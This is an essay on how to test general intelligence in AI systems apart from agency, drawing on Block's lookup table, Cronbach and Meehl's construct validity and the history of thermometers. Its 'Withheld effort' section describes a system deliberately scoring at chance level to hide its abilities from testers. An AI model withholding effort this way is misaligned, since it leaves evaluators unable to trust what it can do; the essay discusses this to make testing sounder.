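The check does not show what the obedient system wants, or whether it wants anything, because three different kinds of system would pick the same dishes. One wants to please the tester, another wants something else and cooperates because that helps, and a third wants nothing and turns requests into answers as a calculator does.

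Performance that *stops* following the request is stronger evidence about goals. Suppose the system can always find the safest dish for a guest with a nut allergy, but picks at random when the tester asks for the most dangerous one. Both requests depend on knowing which dishes contain nuts, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The system may have a goal that conflicts with the request, or its developers may have trained it to refuse without giving it any such goal.

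### Six systems compared

Six systems show where each kind of measure goes wrong:

- a random policy;
- a giant lookup table, which holds a good reply to every possible input;
- an echo program, which returns whatever it receives;
- a pure predictor, which gives accurate probabilities in many fields but does not act to bring anything about;
- a learner that works out what earns reward and then avoids it;
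- a model that follows instructions well in many fields.

Suppose the predictor, the reward-avoider and the instruction-follower are generally intelligent and the other three systems are not. A false positive is a high score for a system that lacks general intelligence, and a false negative is a low score for a system that has it.

The measures are reward in many environments (Legg and Hutter's measure), success at whatever goal the system's behaviour suggests, the tendency to gain resources or control, log loss, a battery of human tasks, and games with no stated goal, such as those in ARC-AGI-3. The last column gives the result under the five requirements. Where the table lists no error, the measure assesses the system correctly.

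| System | False positives | False negatives | Under the five requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | None, if the test is long enough for luck to even out | None | Low |
| Giant lookup table | All six measures, because it has a good response to everything | None | High, a **false positive** |
| Echo program | Inferred goal, because it always succeeds in repeating its input | None | Low |
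| Pure predictor | None | Reward, inferred goal, control and games, because it does not pursue anything; the battery, if it continues the questions instead of answering them | High, if the tester arranges for the right answer to come next |
| Learner that avoids reward | None | Any measure on which doing well earns it reward | High, once the tester reverses the reward |
| Instruction-following model | None | Reward, if it treats the number as more text; control, because it gathers resources only when asked | High |

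The echo program would do well on some tasks. It would get full marks for repeating a list of digits, though not for reversing one, and it would forecast tomorrow's temperature fairly well by repeating today's. A tester needs a wide range of tasks to show its limits.

If the range includes chess, the tester can ask the pure predictor which move a champion would make next, and have a small program play that move. The tester has to declare the program as part of the system. Using varied elicitation methods corrects most of the false negatives in the table, but a capable system that responds to none of them would still get a low score.

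### Block's lookup table

Block describes how a large team might build the lookup table for conversation. The team lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side makes only sensible remarks. Each time the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine could talk for an hour about anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

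Nobody could build this machine. Block roughly estimates that an hour of conversation would require 10^1500 entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. But he argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence *consists in* the capacity to respond sensibly.

Lookup tables are less of a worry in practice. There are about 81 quintillion pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table with a trillion stored products would cover about one pair in 81 million. If the tester chooses questions at random after the table is finished, the table will almost certainly fail.

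The full-sized table would still pass, and no further questioning within the planned length of the test would expose it. Chollet's measure would give it a low score, but only if the tester knew that the designers had built in the answers. Block makes a similar point about a proposal to count only systems that avoid explosive growth in the searching they do. He says that anyone who adds that condition has accepted that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the system.

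### Construct validity

Researchers have no agreed definition of general intelligence against which to check a test score. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to defend a test without one. It uses *construct* to mean an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists assume affects test results but cannot observe directly.

In their example, a psychologist claims that a test measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate (0.50) with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. But the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense the person is (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), and hardly at all with career aims or social class. Together these results favour the anxiety interpretation,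 though none of them defines anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs a *nomological network*, which researchers revise as results come in. Suppose somebody builds an intelligence test and finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities correlate with one another but only weakly with reaction time. They conclude that intelligence is skill with words. Then they try a block puzzle, which the examiner explains in mime, and find that scores on it correlate with scores on the verbal tasks. So intelligence cannot be just skill with words, and they have to change the theory.

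A tester could defend an agency-free criterion by making predictions that might turn out to be false. For example:

- Connecting a question-answering system to a clock that regularly prompts it to look for things to do should raise its agency score but not its ability score.
- Teaching the system organic chemistry should raise its ability score but not its agency score.
- Two tests with different tasks from the same range should rank systems in much the same order.

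*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, uses the term *convergent validity* for whether a test's results correlate with those of tests of similar things, and *discriminant validity* for whether they don't correlate with those of tests of different things. If Chai and Railton are right that acting makes systems more intelligent, scores for intelligence and agency will tend to rise together even if each test measures what it should. Changing one attribute at a time would therefore be more informative than a correlation across systems.

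Suppose the clock raised the ability score by 30 points. Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations for a failed prediction. The test may not measure ability, the theory that separates ability from agency may be wrong, or the experiment may be flawed. For instance, the clock may have given the system more time to think. The tester would need further experiments to choose between these explanations, but could run them without already knowing which systems are intelligent, so the procedure is not viciously circular.

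Cronbach and Meehl also mention personality tests on which people's scores change if the examiner says "make yourself look good to an employer" instead of "tell the truth". Such a change limits how far the score can reflect someone's typical behaviour. In a goal-substitution check, the tester wants the results to change with the instructions, because the check concerns what a system can do, not what it typically does. The same result can therefore support one interpretation of a test and undermine another. This fits Cronbach and Meehl's view that researchers validate "a principle for making inferences" and not the test itself.

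Researchers often skip this validation. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in invented languages to illustrate the danger. Models that had done well on established benchmarks struggled with these tasks. GPT-4, for example, had scored 86.4% on a test of academic knowledge and 92.0% on one of mathematical word problems. According to the paper, some of the benchmarks probably measure reasoning less well than people suppose, since the new tasks call for a kind of abstraction that reasoning requires. A less likely explanation is that the benchmarks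 and the new tasks measure different abilities.

### How thermometers improved

Cronbach and Meehl compare the validation of a test with the history of the thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang, who has studied that history in detail, describes a circle that seems to make thermometers impossible to check in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, researchers could plot its volume against the true temperature, but they would need a thermometer they already trust. A good theory of heat might settle the question, but developing one also requires a trustworthy thermometer.

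Scientists got out of the circle by starting with an imperfect standard, using it to learn more, and then correcting it. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*. The earliest standard was the feeling of warmth. People came to trust glass tubes of liquid because the liquid usually rose when they felt warmer. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while the tube gives a single reading. So people eventually trusted the tube more than their sense of warmth, although they had first accepted it because it agreed with that sense.

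Thermometers with numerical scales brought new disagreements. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book, gives figures for three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100°C. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol thermometer reads 44°C and the water thermometer reads 26°C.

The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they were right.

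Human intelligence tests have a similar history. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and looked for another explanation for the complaints.

People's impressions of machines are an even less reliable starting point. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock replies. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A tester can still begin with rough judgements about which systems are intelligent, as long as later results can overturn them.

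The tester can also borrow Regnault's method. Two teams could each draw their own tasks from the same range, choose their own prompts and test the same systems. If a system scores 80% with one team and 50% with the other, at least one of the scores depends heavily on something other than the system's ability. The teams could discover this without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

### Where the comparison with temperature fails

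Agreement between instruments was only part of the case for thermometers. Physicists also developed a theory of heat, based on the motion of molecules, that explains why mercury expands when it gets hotter. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that explains test scores nearly as well. Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, find useful parallels between psychological measurement and the history of temperature, but following a similar method does not guarantee the same success. Chang himself says that epistemic iteration can reach a dead end, and gives alchemy as an example.

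Temperature also puts objects in a single order, whereas one system may be better at law and another at chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports Joel Michell's complaint that psychologists assume mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that some statistical models of test results do test it. The entry also reports Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt's view that concepts such as poverty are too varied to fit on one scale without losing meaning. If general intelligence is similarly varied, separate scores for different abilities will describe a system more accurately than a total.

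Unlike the boiling point of water, which does not change when a committee chooses it as a standard, a benchmark may become less valid once it is popular, because AI companies train their models to do well on the tests that people watch. Drawing new tasks helps, but a company can still train a model on the published range of tasks.

### Every choice of tasks reflects somebody's goals

Whoever chooses the tasks decides what is worth doing, so one could object that these requirements only move the problem. But that choice, like any scoring standard, is the tester's and assumes nothing about the system's own goals.

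The choice of weights can still be unfair. Suppose one system scores 90 in law and 40 in chemistry, and another scores 50 in law and 80 in chemistry. The first has the higher average only if law gets more than half the weight. The tester can publish the scores for each subject and state the weight at which the ranking changes. If one system scored higher in both subjects, it would rank first under any weights.

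Publishing the weights does not help with abilities that no tester has thought of. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) argues that an evaluator can reliably assess a system's general intelligence only if the two are similar enough in what they sense and how they interpret it. The less similar they are, the less accurate the evaluator's judgements become. A dolphin, for instance, might do badly on every task that people know how to mark and still be very good at solving problems that involve echoes. The score therefore shows how general a system is within a stated range of tasks, and testers should not treat a low score as proof that the system has no intelligence of another kind.

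### Withheld effort

A system can defeat any test of behaviour by deliberately doing badly. Block distinguishes a *disposition* to act intelligently from a *capacity* to do so. Someone who is paralysed, or who thinks it unwise to seem clever, may lack the disposition to answer intelligently but still has the capacity.

Like the learner that avoids reward, a careless faker can be detected because it does worse than chance. But on 100 questions with four options each, a system that guesses will get about 25 right, and a careful faker would aim for that score. If it did so under every kind of elicitation, its answers would look exactly like guesses.

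Testers should report ability as a lower limit, since a low score shows only that these methods did not get good answers out of the system. A test that admits only agents would have the same weakness, probably more severely, since a system needs something like a goal to withhold effort consistently.

A separate agency score helps testers decide which low intelligence scores to check first. They have no reason to suspect that a thermostat is hiding knowledge when it fails a chemistry exam. If a system has persistently pursued goals in many other situations, they have more reason to doubt a low score and to look for evidence inside the system, though that evidence may not settle the matter.

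### Usefulness and intelligence

Someone might accept all this but object that the result measures a system's usefulness rather than its intelligence. Dhar and colleagues would not see that as a defect, because they want evaluation to reflect how people use models.

But a system can be useful without being general, and vice versa. A pocket calculator is very useful to a shopkeeper but would score close to zero on a wide range of tasks. A system that solved unfamiliar puzzles in every field might score very high but be of little use to anyone if each answer took a month or was extremely expensive. A tester who includes unfamiliar tasks measures something closer to what most people mean by general intelligence, even if buyers care more about price.

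Block's lookup table makes the objection harder to answer. It would be as useful as a brilliant adviser for an hour, but Block would still say that it had no intelligence. If he is right, a test of behaviour leaves something out. He suggests that this is a certain richness in how the system processes information. The richness may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say exactly what it is.

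On Block's view, a lookup table that made a robot start projects unasked would be no more intelligent than one that only talked, so the element it lacks is not agency. A tester who agrees with him should therefore examine how a system arrives at its answers. A pure predictor could pass that test without having goals of its own.
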